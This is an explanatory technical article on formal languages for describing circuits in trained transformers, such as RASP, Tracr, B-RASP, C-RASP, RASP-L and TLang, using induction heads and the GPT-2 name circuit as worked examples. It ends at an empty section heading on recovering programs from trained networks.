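# Intermediate representation languages for reverse-engineered neural circuits

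## Why learned computation needs a written notation

An intermediate representation for neural circuits is a formal language for describing what a trained network computes, at a level between the network's raw weights and a human explanation. Software can generate, check and transform text in this language, and people can read it. The idea comes from compilers, which translate source code into machine code. Researchers apply it to neural networks in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to use a network's weights and internal values to recover the algorithm it has learned.

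Researchers have worked out how language models continue a repeated pattern, choose between two names in a sentence and predict where a line of text will break. They report their findings in a mix of English, algebra, diagrams and plots, so readers cannot run the descriptions or use a program to compare them with the network.

### How a transformer computes

Most of these findings concern transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the network then keeps one vector for each position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds a result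 back, which stays there unless a later layer subtracts it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

A layer consists of an attention part followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream before layer $\ell$, then Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the update as

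$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving aside a step that rescales the vectors.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel and whose outputs add up. In each head, the QK part (for query and key) decides where to look. It compares the vector at the current position $t$ with the vector at every position $s$ up to $t$, and turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. The OV part (for output and value) decides what to copy from there:

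$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_t)^\top (W_K x_s)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s .$$

Here $x_t$ is the residual stream at position $t$, the four $W$ matrices are learned weights, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the internal width of the head. The softmax function exponentiates each score, which makes it positive, and then divides by the total, so a head puts more weight on some positions than on others but never puts all of it on one.

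The MLP works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### Features, superposition and circuits

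The individual numbers in these vectors rarely mean anything on their own. A single neuron in an MLP often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in a network's activations that each represent one property of the input or output, such as "this token is a name". The length of the activation vector's projection onto a feature's direction gives the feature's strength. Some properties need more than one direction. For example, researchers have found that models place the months of the year around a circle. Barez and colleagues define a feature broadly enough to include such shapes.

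In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles, so a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others. Elhage and colleagues note that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have already added to the stream. This creates pressure towards superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, because neurons can respond to several concepts even when features do not outnumber them.

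A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. Its nodes may be whole components, such as attention heads, or single features, and its edges represent the flow of information between them. A circuit whose nodes are heads does not translate directly into one whose nodes are features.

### Induction, a circuit of two heads

The best-known circuit in transformers produces a behaviour called induction. Given the tokens "k r m k", the network predicts "r", because "r" followed the earlier "k". In a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues traced this behaviour to two kinds of attention head acting in sequence.

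A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies the earlier token's identity into the later position's residual stream. An induction head in the second layer then compares the current token with these copied identities.

| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Does the mark match the final "k"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | none | no |
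| 2 | r | k | yes |
| 3 | m | r | no |
| 4 | k | m | no |

The QK part of the induction head matches position 4 to position 2. The OV part then copies the token at position 2, "r", and raises its logit. This takes at least two layers because one head must write the marks before another can search them.

The rule holds whatever the tokens are, even in random sequences. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used this fact in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* to redefine an induction head as any head that, when the input is a repeated string of random tokens, attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current one and raises that token's probability. They argued that such heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it sees more of a text. Their evidence is strong and causal in small attention-only models, but mainly correlational in large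 ones. Because the 2021 paper used "induction head" for a known mechanism and the 2022 paper used it for an observed behaviour, a reader who meets the term in an account of a large model cannot tell from the words alone which claim the writer is making.

### The comparison with compilers

A compiler's intermediate representation removes this kind of looseness and saves labour. Translating programs directly from five languages to four types of processor would take twenty translators, one for each pair. Nine are enough if each language has one translator into a common form and each processor has one out of it. The common form has a fixed grammar and a defined meaning for each instruction, so tools can check a program, or rewrite it into a faster equivalent, whatever language it came from. In 1958 a committee of the computer users' group SHARE proposed UNCOL, an intermediate language for all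 compilers and all machines, but it proved too ambitious and nobody ever fully specified it. Narrower designs have succeeded, such as LLVM, which serves compilers for C, Swift and Rust among others.

Interpretability has a similar problem of many-to-many translation. Several methods extract descriptions from networks, and several kinds of work (testing, comparing, editing) need those descriptions as input. These methods work in the same direction as a decompiler, which starts from machine code and reconstructs something a programmer can read. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's parameters to a program binary and its architecture to the machine that runs it. Interpretability researchers have better access to the systems they study than most scientists do. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic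 Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) notes that they can measure every weight and activation exactly, repeat experiments perfectly, and change any internal value during a run.

The comparison also fails in other ways that determine what a notation has to look like. A decompiler tries to recover source code that once existed. The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that training goes straight from an objective to parameters, with nothing like source code in between. A trained network therefore may not contain a short, tidy program to find.

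Networks also compute differently from ordinary programs. According to Rousell's *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation*, an ordinary program follows one or a few threads through discrete branches and computes exact values, while in a network many components act at once and each contributes an approximate value to a sum. A transformer has no equivalent of an "if" statement that runs one block of code and skips another. Its variables also have no addresses. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the coordinates themselves don't identify variables.

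Redundancy is a further complication because a network can compensate for a component that an analyst disables, whereas a decompiled program does not replace a deleted function. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes heads in this model that copy a name to the output only after someone disables the heads that normally do so.

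### What prose and diagrams leave out

The study that found these backup heads describes the most detailed circuit of its time, and it also shows how much a careful prose account can leave open. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". On sentences from 15 templates, it assigns a higher probability to the right name than to the repeated one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues describe the method as three steps: find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. They attribute these steps to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Heads called name movers carry out the last step by attending to names and copying the one that other heads have not suppressed.

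Rousell asks how, in this account, a head recognises which tokens are names and how it copies one. Wang and colleagues offer evidence about copying. When they multiplied the residual stream at a name by the OV weights of each name mover, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They do not explain recognition. They did not intervene on the MLPs or the embeddings, and they set aside the name movers' keys, the vectors against which a head matches its query, reasoning that these probably held little information specific to the task. Yet the model cannot do the task when every MLP after the first layer is disabled. The word "name" in the three-step description stands for a computation that nobody had examined. Rousell had to fill this gap by hand when writing an idealised version of the circuit in TLang, a language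 that compiles into transformer weights, using a feature that the embedding sets to 1 for every token on a list of names.

Wang and colleagues ran strict tests on their circuit. They checked whether the 26 heads could do the task alone, whether the set left out any head that mattered, and whether it included any that did not. They reported that the circuit failed the hardest of these tests. The tests evaluated the list of heads but not the three-step algorithm, which is written in English. No procedure runs that algorithm alongside the network.

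Rousell complains that current descriptions are incomplete as well as imprecise. A description can explain exactly how one head works and still omit other heads that contribute. For example, researchers tested the two-head account of induction with causal scrubbing, a method that swaps activations which a hypothesis treats as interchangeable. The account explained only 35% of the reduction in prediction error that the induction head brought on repetitive text. To explain more, they had to expand the hypothesis so that the previous-token head attended to the last three tokens and two more heads attended to copies of the current token. Elhage and colleagues had already recorded that their first-layer head also attends, more weakly, to the current token and to the one two places back. The standard summary omits this detail because a sentence such as "the head attends to the previous token" does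 not state how strongly the head attends to each token.

According to Barez and colleagues, different groups also measure success with incompatible metrics, and published accounts often rest on selected examples. They warn that researchers scrutinize whether an explanation is understandable more than whether it is faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations over true ones.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

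"Faithful" has two meanings. A description has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and internal faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the network's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the second kind explanatory faithfulness and define it by how close the description's intermediate values $s_i$ are to the network's activations $x_i$ at each layer $i$, for inputs from a stated distribution.

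A program can match an induction circuit's outputs without describing its internal steps. Consider a short program that scans the text backwards for the last earlier occurrence of the current token and returns the token that followed it. On "k r m k" it returns "r", and on ordinary inputs it may agree with the network every time. In the network, a previous-token head marks each position with the token before it. If an experimenter swaps the marks at positions 2 and 3 after this head has acted, the mark "k" moves from "r" to "m", and an idealised two-head network will predict "m". A description that includes the marks as a variable predicts this change, but the backward scan has no such variable and still returns "r".

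*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) formally defines this kind of experiment using two maps. One translates the network's activations into the description's variables, and the other translates each change to one of those variables into a change to the activations. A faithful description has to agree with the network under these paired changes as well as on untouched runs. This is much harder than agreeing on untouched runs alone, but it is the standard that matters for anyone who wants to edit a network or predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, where two mechanisms that agree on ordinary text may behave differently.

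### Five requirements

To make up for these losses, a notation has to meet five requirements: expressiveness, checkable faithfulness, composability, readability and tool support. These overlap with the criteria in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) that explanations be compositional, faithful and concise. The requirements apply to a language, whereas the five dimensions that Barez and colleagues propose are for evaluating a particular finding: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Writing a finding in a suitable language can make it definite enough to evaluate on these dimensions, but cannot make it complete or stable.

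A notation is expressive if it can represent what networks do, including weighted attention, sums of many small contributions, features in superposition and the nonlinear computation in MLPs. A language in which each head must pick exactly one position can express the usual summary of induction but not the fuller version with three earlier tokens.

A description's faithfulness can be checked only if the description specifies the inputs it covers, the activations each of its variables stands for, and the size of error it allows. Gauderis and colleagues require that each component's explanation be enough, on its own, to rebuild a component whose behaviour differs from the original by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. This rules out true but uninformative explanations, such as calling a component "a mathematical function".

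A description is composable if its meaning follows from the meanings of its parts and how they connect. Labels that describe a part by its purpose tend to break this rule. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, for example, the output of induction heads signals that a name has occurred before and where, rather than predicting the token that followed last time. The label "continues repeated patterns" would therefore not fit into a description of the whole circuit, but a description of what the heads read and write would.

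Readability trades off against expressiveness. The raw weights describe the network completely and exactly, but they don't help a reader understand it. Elhage and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when they reduced a one-layer model to tables that relate tokens to tokens. The tables fully explained the algorithm, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table had about 2.5 billion entries. Gauderis and colleagues measure the burden on the reader by description length, the number of bits in a description. This measure is imperfect because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark, a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

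Tool support means that software can parse a description, run it and compare it with the network without human help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for explanations detailed enough to be "runnable", and Rousell lists what a runnable notation would make possible. Automated methods would have a target format to decompile into, and researchers could measure faithfulness with a program instead of designing a new experiment for every claim. They could also compile a known algorithm into weights and test whether a circuit-finding method recovers it.

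## Languages that compile into transformer weights

Several programming languages let a person write an algorithm as a short program and compile it into a transformer. Interpretability usually works in the other direction, starting with a network and working out its algorithm. The languages are still useful for describing trained networks, because compilation gives each program an exact meaning. They also differ in which computations they can express, which limits the networks each one can describe.

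### RASP

Most of these languages descend from RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). For an input of $n$ tokens, a RASP program works only with sequences of length $n$ and with $n \times n$ tables of true and false values. It starts from the sequences `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the positions, counted from 0), and builds everything else with elementwise functions, `select` and `aggregate`.

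An elementwise function acts on every position separately, as an MLP does. For example, `indices + 1` gives [1, 2] on the input "hi". Weiss and colleagues allow any elementwise function because a large enough MLP can approximate almost any function.

The operation `select` plays the role of an attention head's QK part. It takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition, and builds a table with a row for each query and a column for each key. An entry is true if that key and that query satisfy the condition. The operation `aggregate` plays the role of the OV part: in each row, it averages the values in the columns marked true. For example,

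$$S = \text{select}([0,1,2],\,[1,2,3],\,<) = \begin{bmatrix} T & F & F \\ T & T & F \\ T & T & T \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \text{aggregate}(S,\,[10,20,30]) = [10,15,20].$$

The second result is 15 because the keys 0 and 1 are both less than the query 2, so `aggregate` averages 10 and 20. When a row selects a single position, `aggregate` returns that position's value unchanged, so programs can move letters as well as numbers. When a row selects nothing, the result is a default value that the programmer can set.

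RASP has no loops that depend on the input, since a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether one position selects another depends only on the values at those two positions. The `selector_width` operation counts the true entries in each row of a selector, and programmers can build it from other operations.

### Induction as a RASP program

Induction takes three lines:

```
prev    = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
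match   = select(prev, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <=)
predict = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

The first line acts as the previous-token head, giving each position the token before it. The second selects every position whose `prev` equals the current token, and the third copies the token found there. With a blank as the default, the program runs as follows on "k r m k".

| Index | `tokens` | `prev` | Indices that `match` selects | `predict` |
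|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | k | blank | none | blank |
| 1 | r | k | none | blank |
| 2 | m | r | none | blank |
| 3 | k | m | 1 | r |

The condition `<=` keeps the program from attending to later positions. RASP's attention runs in both directions by default, so without this condition index 0 would select index 1 and read "r".

Because `prev` is a variable in the program, swapping its values at indices 1 and 2 changes the output to "m", as the same swap does in the idealised two-head network.

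The program fails on "k r k m k", where `match` selects both "r" and "m". RASP cannot average two letters, whereas a trained head would divide its attention and raise both logits. `select` also cannot pick the more recent match directly, because that requires comparing the two candidates with each other. A programmer can work around this by numbering the occurrences of each token with `selector_width`. The final "k" is the third, so the program looks for the position that follows the second "k" and finds "m". This gives a definite answer but adds a counting step, so it would misdescribe the internal steps of an ordinary induction head.

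Weiss and colleagues used a program to work out how many layers and heads a transformer would need, but did not turn the program into weights. They made each `aggregate` a head and placed it in a later layer than its inputs. The induction program needs two layers with one head in each. To test such predictions, they trained four transformers of the predicted size on each of eight tasks, including reversing a sequence, sorting it and counting its tokens. The best network for each task exceeded 99.5% accuracy, except on one task, where it reached 96%. Removing one of the two layers cut the average accuracy on reversal from 99.9% to 23.1%.

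A network's size is weak evidence of the method it uses. In the trained reversal network, the second-layer head attended just as the program prescribed, but the first-layer head appeared to compute the sequence's length differently. Networks trained to sort performed almost as well with one layer as with two. They seem to have taken advantage of the small alphabet by counting how often each token occurred. Weiss and colleagues got networks to follow their programs for sorting and two other tasks by rewarding the prescribed attention patterns during training. This shows that transformers can carry out those programs, but it doesn't show that they would learn them without that guidance.

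A single task can also have many RASP solutions. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, a study of when two networks share an algorithm, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six different RASP programs for checking whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation.

### Tracr, from program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a program into a complete set of transformer weights. The compiler first traces the program into a graph of operations and works out every value that each variable can take. There are finitely many values because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length. The compiler then translates each operation into an attention head or an MLP, assigns these parts to layers, gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream and fills in the weight matrices.

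Tracr encodes a variable in one of two ways. A categorical variable, such as a token, gets one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension of its current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable gets a single dimension that holds its value.

For `select`, Tracr builds a matrix $\tilde W$ that gives a score of 1 to every pair of query and key that satisfies the condition and 0 to every other pair. A softmax cannot attend to nothing, so Tracr requires a beginning-of-sequence token as a fallback and computes

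$$W_{QK} = 100\,\left(\tilde W + \tfrac12\, x_{\text{one}}\, x_{\text{bos}}^{\top}\right).$$

Here $x_{\text{one}}$ is a direction that always has the value 1, and $x_{\text{bos}}$ marks the beginning-of-sequence token. Selected positions score 100, the beginning token 50 and all others 0. After the softmax, the selected positions share practically all the attention equally. If no position is selected, the beginning token gets practically all of it, which reproduces RASP's default.

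For `aggregate`, Tracr makes an OV matrix that reads from the subspace of one variable and writes to the subspace of another. Elementwise functions become MLPs, which act as lookup tables for categorical inputs and outputs and as piecewise approximations for numerical ones. Counting requires both an attention layer and an MLP, because attention computes averages rather than sums. To count $w$ selected positions, a head attends to them and to the beginning token but reads a 1 only from the beginning token. The head outputs the average, $x = 1/(1+w)$, and the next MLP computes $w = 1/x - 1$.

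Not every RASP program fits this scheme. Adding the score matrices of two selectors gives 2 where both conditions hold, 1 where one holds and 0 elsewhere. A head can compute "and" by keeping only the 2s. To compute "or", it would have to treat 1 and 2 alike, but the scaling that separates 1 from 0 also separates 2 from 1. Lindner and colleagues proved that, apart from special cases, no single head can compute "or". Tracr therefore rejects all combined selectors.

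The induction program does not need its "and", because Tracr has a mode that stops every head from attending to later positions. Numbering the occurrences would take many dimensions, because the match would need a variable with one dimension for every pair of token and number. Tracr lets a head copy a categorical value only if the head never attends to more than one token. The three-line program is therefore valid only for inputs in which each token has at most one match.

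### The cost of separate subspaces

Tracr reserves a subspace for each variable in every layer, even if only one layer uses the variable. A compiled program that computes the fraction of earlier tokens equal to "x" has a 14-dimensional residual stream, and 12 of those dimensions hold the input embeddings. An induction program with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need about 150,000 dimensions for the variables `tokens`, `prev` and `predict`, whereas a small language model has hundreds.

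Compiled networks contain no superposition. Each variable lies along the coordinate axes, so a reader can find it by looking at individual numbers in the residual stream, which rarely works in a trained model. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to turn Tracr weights back into RASP code, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. Thurnherr and Riesen attribute this to the simple form of the weights.

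Lindner and colleagues tried to create superposition by compressing their networks. They froze the weights and trained a single matrix that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with a penalty for changing the final output or the output of any layer. The program that counts "x" tokens shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. In an 8-dimensional version, the important variables mostly kept their own dimensions, the embeddings of irrelevant tokens disappeared, and the position indices overlapped.

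A compressed network compiled from a sorting program still sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original stayed at about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way. The network had switched from storing each token's target position as a category to storing it as a number. The RASP program still described what the network did, but no longer how it represented that position. Lindner and colleagues had hoped that compression would give them realistic networks with known algorithms, but this result shows that compression can change the algorithm.

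Besides superposition, Tracr leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. RASP's attention is all or nothing, so a program cannot represent a previous-token head that also attends weakly to the token two places back. RASP also returns definite symbols, while the heads in a language model slightly raise or lower the probabilities of many tokens. For these reasons, Lindner and colleagues consider compiled models a minimum test for interpretability methods.

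### Training networks that convert into code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen built on Tracr in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) to learn programs through training instead of writing them by hand. They restrict a transformer to resemble Tracr's output from the start. Each variable has its own subspace, every head and MLP reads a fixed set of variables and writes a new one, and attention follows a discrete rule that matches each query value to one key value. After training, software can convert the weights directly into Python code.

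The program describes the network exactly, but this requires a network without superposition or graded attention, whose components cannot read arbitrary mixtures of directions. Training is also harder, because gradient descent cannot directly make discrete choices such as which variable a head should read. The method produces a new, readable network, so it does not explain a language model already trained in the ordinary way.

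### B-RASP and the most recent match

RASP is too permissive for proving theorems about real transformers. In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) object that its selectors can apply any condition to a pair of values, whereas a real head computes a dot product, and that its MLPs can compute any function. RASP also assumes that attention is divided equally among the selected positions and is zero everywhere else. Nobody knows whether ordinary softmax attention can always reproduce this exactly. Researchers have defined stricter dialects whose expressive power they can compare with that of known logics.

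B-RASP, from Yang, Chiang and Angluin's *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023), allows only true and false values and uses hard attention, in which a head attends to exactly one position. An attention operation picks the leftmost or rightmost position that satisfies a condition, reads a value there and falls back on a default if no position qualifies. This removes the difficulty with repeated matches. Let $Q_k(i)$ be true if the token at position $i$ is "k". Induction over the alphabet k, r, m then needs operations such as

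$$P_k(i) := \blacktriangleright_j [\,j<i,\ 1\,]\ Q_k(j) : 0,$$

$$Y_r(i) := \blacktriangleright_j [\,j<i,\ (Q_k(i)\wedge P_k(j)) \vee (Q_r(i)\wedge P_r(j)) \vee (Q_m(i)\wedge P_m(j))\,]\ Q_r(j) : 0.$$

The triangle means "take the rightmost such $j$". $P_k(i)$ is true if the previous token is "k". $Y_r(i)$ is true if "r" is the token at the most recent earlier position whose previous token matches the token at $i$. In "k r k m k", that position for the final "k" holds "m", so $Y_m$ is true and $Y_r$ is false. The program needs a separate $P$ and $Y$ for every symbol, so a vocabulary of 50,000 would require 100,000 lines.

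Yang and colleagues proved that B-RASP programs and transformers with this kind of attention can be translated into each other. Both recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are the sets of strings that first-order logic with order can define. A formula in this logic can describe which symbols positions hold and which positions come first, and it can apply these conditions to all positions or to some position. One example is "some position holds b and every later position holds e".

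Because B-RASP corresponds to a logic, the logic's known limits also apply to it. B-RASP cannot express parity, such as whether a string contains an odd number of b's, and it can check nested brackets only up to a fixed depth. The theorem covers only hard attention, and Yang and colleagues describe their work as a stepping stone towards softmax transformers. They point out that trained transformers often concentrate their attention on very few positions and in practice fail to learn parity, so hard attention may be more realistic than it seems.

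### C-RASP and counting

Yang and Chiang's own dialect, C-RASP, replaces the search for one position with counting. Its basic operation, $\#[j \le i]\,P(j)$, gives the number of positions up to $i$ at which $P$ is true. Programs can add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the comparisons with "and" and "not". To check whether brackets of one type balance, a program counts opening and closing brackets, flags every position where closing ones are ahead, and counts the flags. It accepts if there are no flags and the final counts are equal. The string "())(" fails, although its final counts are equal:

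| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Closing brackets ahead? | no | no | yes | no |
| Flags so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

C-RASP compiles exactly into softmax transformers for inputs of any length. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the beginning token and the $i$ tokens so far turns a count $C(i)$ into $C(i)/(i+1)$. All counts at a position have the same divisor, so comparisons between them stay correct. The compiler stores each value together with its negative, so the vector's average is zero and layer normalisation changes only the vector's scale. The number of layers is at most the nesting depth of the counts, which is two for the brackets.

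Yang and Chiang also proved that, conversely, C-RASP can express anything computed by a softmax transformer that has no position encodings, cannot attend to later positions and stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits.

B-RASP can still answer some questions that C-RASP cannot, such as whether the last symbol other than "e" is "b". B-RASP answers this with one operation, which finds the rightmost symbol that is not "e" and tests it. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that C-RASP cannot answer it, even with extra functions that test whether a position is odd or even and which positions are neighbours. C-RASP relies on counting, and a count gives an early symbol the same weight as a recent one.

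The same limit applies to induction. With neighbour functions, C-RASP can express induction when the current token has one earlier occurrence. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) shows that C-RASP can also handle several occurrences if the task is to return the token that followed the first, but not if it is to return the token that followed the last. C-RASP can easily count how often each token has followed the current one, which is closer to how a softmax head with several equally good matches raises several logits.

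| Task | RASP | B-RASP | C-RASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of b's odd? | yes | no | no |
| Do brackets of one type balance, at any depth? | yes | no | yes |
| Is the last symbol other than "e" a "b"? | yes | yes | no |
| Induction with one match | yes | yes | yes, with neighbour functions |
| Induction from the most recent of several matches | yes, by numbering occurrences | yes | no |

The entries in RASP's column depend largely on its unrestricted functions. For example, a RASP program can compute parity with only a count and a remainder after division by two, but this relies on the assumption that an MLP can compute that remainder for a number of any size.

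First-order logic with majority contains both smaller dialects. It adds statements of the form "more than half of all positions satisfy this" to ordinary first-order logic. Yang and Chiang cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that it can express every transformer whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues note in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) that C-RASP is strictly weaker. A rounded fragment of their own dialect, D-RASP, has exactly the same power as C-RASP. The majority logic can express multiplication of whole numbers, but Yang and Chiang suspect that C-RASP cannot.

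C-RASP has since become the standard formalism for studying softmax decoders, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026). The paper also uses a variant, C\*-RASP, for alphabets that are not fixed in advance. The limits of C-RASP seem to match what networks learn. In experiments with regular languages, *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) found that trained transformers stayed accurate on longer strings when C-RASP could express the language and lost accuracy otherwise.

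### RASP-L

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) introduces RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP designed to study learning rather than to prove results. It is written as a subset of Python, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A program is a list of function calls without branches or loops, and each line compiles into at most one layer. The last element of the output sequence is the predicted next token. The model runs again for each token it generates, so a program can still repeat a step by writing intermediate results into the text.

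RASP-L includes a library of functions, one of which is an induction head. Zhou and colleagues use the language to predict which tasks a transformer will learn in a way that generalizes to longer inputs. Parity and addition lack short RASP-L programs in their usual form, and for such tasks they change the format of the input and intermediate steps until a short program exists. They do not claim that a trained network's weights resemble the compiled program, so a RASP-L program that predicts a network's successes may still misdescribe its mechanism.

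### TLang

Rousell criticizes RASP and Tracr for putting ease of writing programs ahead of realism. TLang's basic elements are the parts of a modern transformer, and according to Rousell it can represent any transformer that uses ReLU MLPs and rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding position. Programs written in these elements are verbose, so TLang adds a second layer of more abstract elements to make them shorter.

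A Feature in TLang is a named direction in the residual stream, and its value is the dot product of that direction with the stream. The programmer can also specify the value that each token's embedding gives the Feature. An Expr is a weighted sum of Features, such as `a + 0.5 * b`. Exprs must be linear because heads and neurons read from and write to the residual stream linearly.

A Neuron has an input Expr, a threshold and an output Expr. Suppose one Feature is 1 when the current token is a name, and another is 1 when the previous token is a name. A Neuron that adds them with a threshold of 1 outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(1+1-1)=1$ when both tokens are names and 0 otherwise, so it computes "and" with the same arithmetic as a real MLP.

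A Head has a list of reading and writing Exprs for its OV part and a list of rotary pairs for its QK part. Rotary embeddings group the dimensions of queries and keys into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. A rotary pair in TLang specifies a query Expr $q$, a key Expr $k$, a pair of dimensions with rotation speed $\theta$, and an offset $\psi$. With the weights that the compiler assigns, the pair adds

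$$(q \cdot x_t)\,(k \cdot x_s)\,\cos\big(\theta\,(t-s)-\psi\big)$$

to the attention score between the current position $t$ and an earlier position $s$. The score peaks at the distance for which $\theta(t-s)=\psi$. A helper function, `n_tokens_back`, sets up the pairs that make a head attend a chosen number of tokens back. When distance should not matter, the compiler uses the slowest pair, whose rotation is negligible over ordinary lengths of text.

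The more abstract elements come from the shapes that researchers have found in trained networks. A Categorical stands for a set of alternatives, such as the letters of the alphabet, whose directions form the corners of a polytope. A Range stands for a quantity, such as the number of characters in a line so far, and places its values along a curve:

$$R[c] = \bigoplus_{p=1}^{k} \sqrt{\lambda_p}\,\big(\cos\theta_p c,\ \sin\theta_p c\big).$$

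The symbol $\bigoplus$ means that each pair of coordinates gets its own dimensions. The weights $\lambda_p$ make the dot product of $R[c_1]$ and $R[c_2]$ depend only on the difference $c_1-c_2$. By default, the dot product falls off in a bell shape as the difference grows. A head can therefore use a rotation and a dot product to test whether two quantities are equal or differ by a set amount.

With names changed slightly, Rousell's induction circuit looks like this:

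```
tok   = Categorical("tok", LETTERS, embed=lambda t: t)
mark  = Categorical("mark", LETTERS)
guess = Categorical("guess", LETTERS, unembed=lambda t: t)
one   = Feature("one", embed=1)

previous_token = Head(qk=n_tokens_back(1, 10*one),
                      ov_in=tok.all(), ov_out=mark.all())
induction      = Head(qk=tok.match(mark, q_coef=10, k_coef=10),
                      ov_in=tok.all(), ov_out=guess.all())
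```

The structure matches that of the RASP program, with `mark` in place of `prev`. The coefficients of 10 set how sharply each head concentrates its attention, which RASP cannot express. If two positions match, the induction head splits its attention between them and raises both letters, so the program needs no special rule for repeated matches.

To compile a program, TLang first breaks the Categoricals and Ranges down into ordinary Features and chooses a direction for each Feature that lacks one. It then converts every Expr into a vector by summing the directions of its Features, weighted by their coefficients, and arranges these vectors into weight matrices. For example, the OV matrix of a head is the sum of $v_{\text{out}} v_{\text{in}}^{\top}$ over its reading and writing pairs. Rousell ran the compiled induction circuit on a sequence containing "A B" and a later "A", and the circuit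 gave "B" a logit of 1.04 and the other letters shown about −0.04.

Writing a circuit at this level exposes problems that a prose description can omit. In the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names, one head marks a token as a duplicate by attending to earlier copies of it. The head also matches the current token with itself, so without a correction it would mark every token. Rousell has the head attend as strongly to the beginning-of-sequence token as to the matching tokens, and write +3 for each position it attends to and a further −6 for the beginning token. With no earlier copy, the current token and the beginning token each get half the attention, giving $\tfrac12(3)+\tfrac12(3-6)=0$. With one earlier copy, each of the three tokens gets a third, giving $\tfrac13(3+3-3)=1$. Rousell invented this correction for the compiled circuit and gives no evidence that GPT-2 small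 does the same.

TLang represents features in superposition only if the programmer chooses overlapping directions. Otherwise, the compiler makes the Features orthogonal, much like Tracr's subspaces. The two compiled circuits are idealised versions that Rousell wrote by hand from published accounts. Rousell demonstrates them on individual prompts but does not compare their weights or activations with those of a trained model. TLang has no method for extracting a program from a trained network, and Rousell says the language still needs ways to handle computations spread over many components, the compression of features and circuits, and the noise left by training.

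## Recovering programs from trained networks

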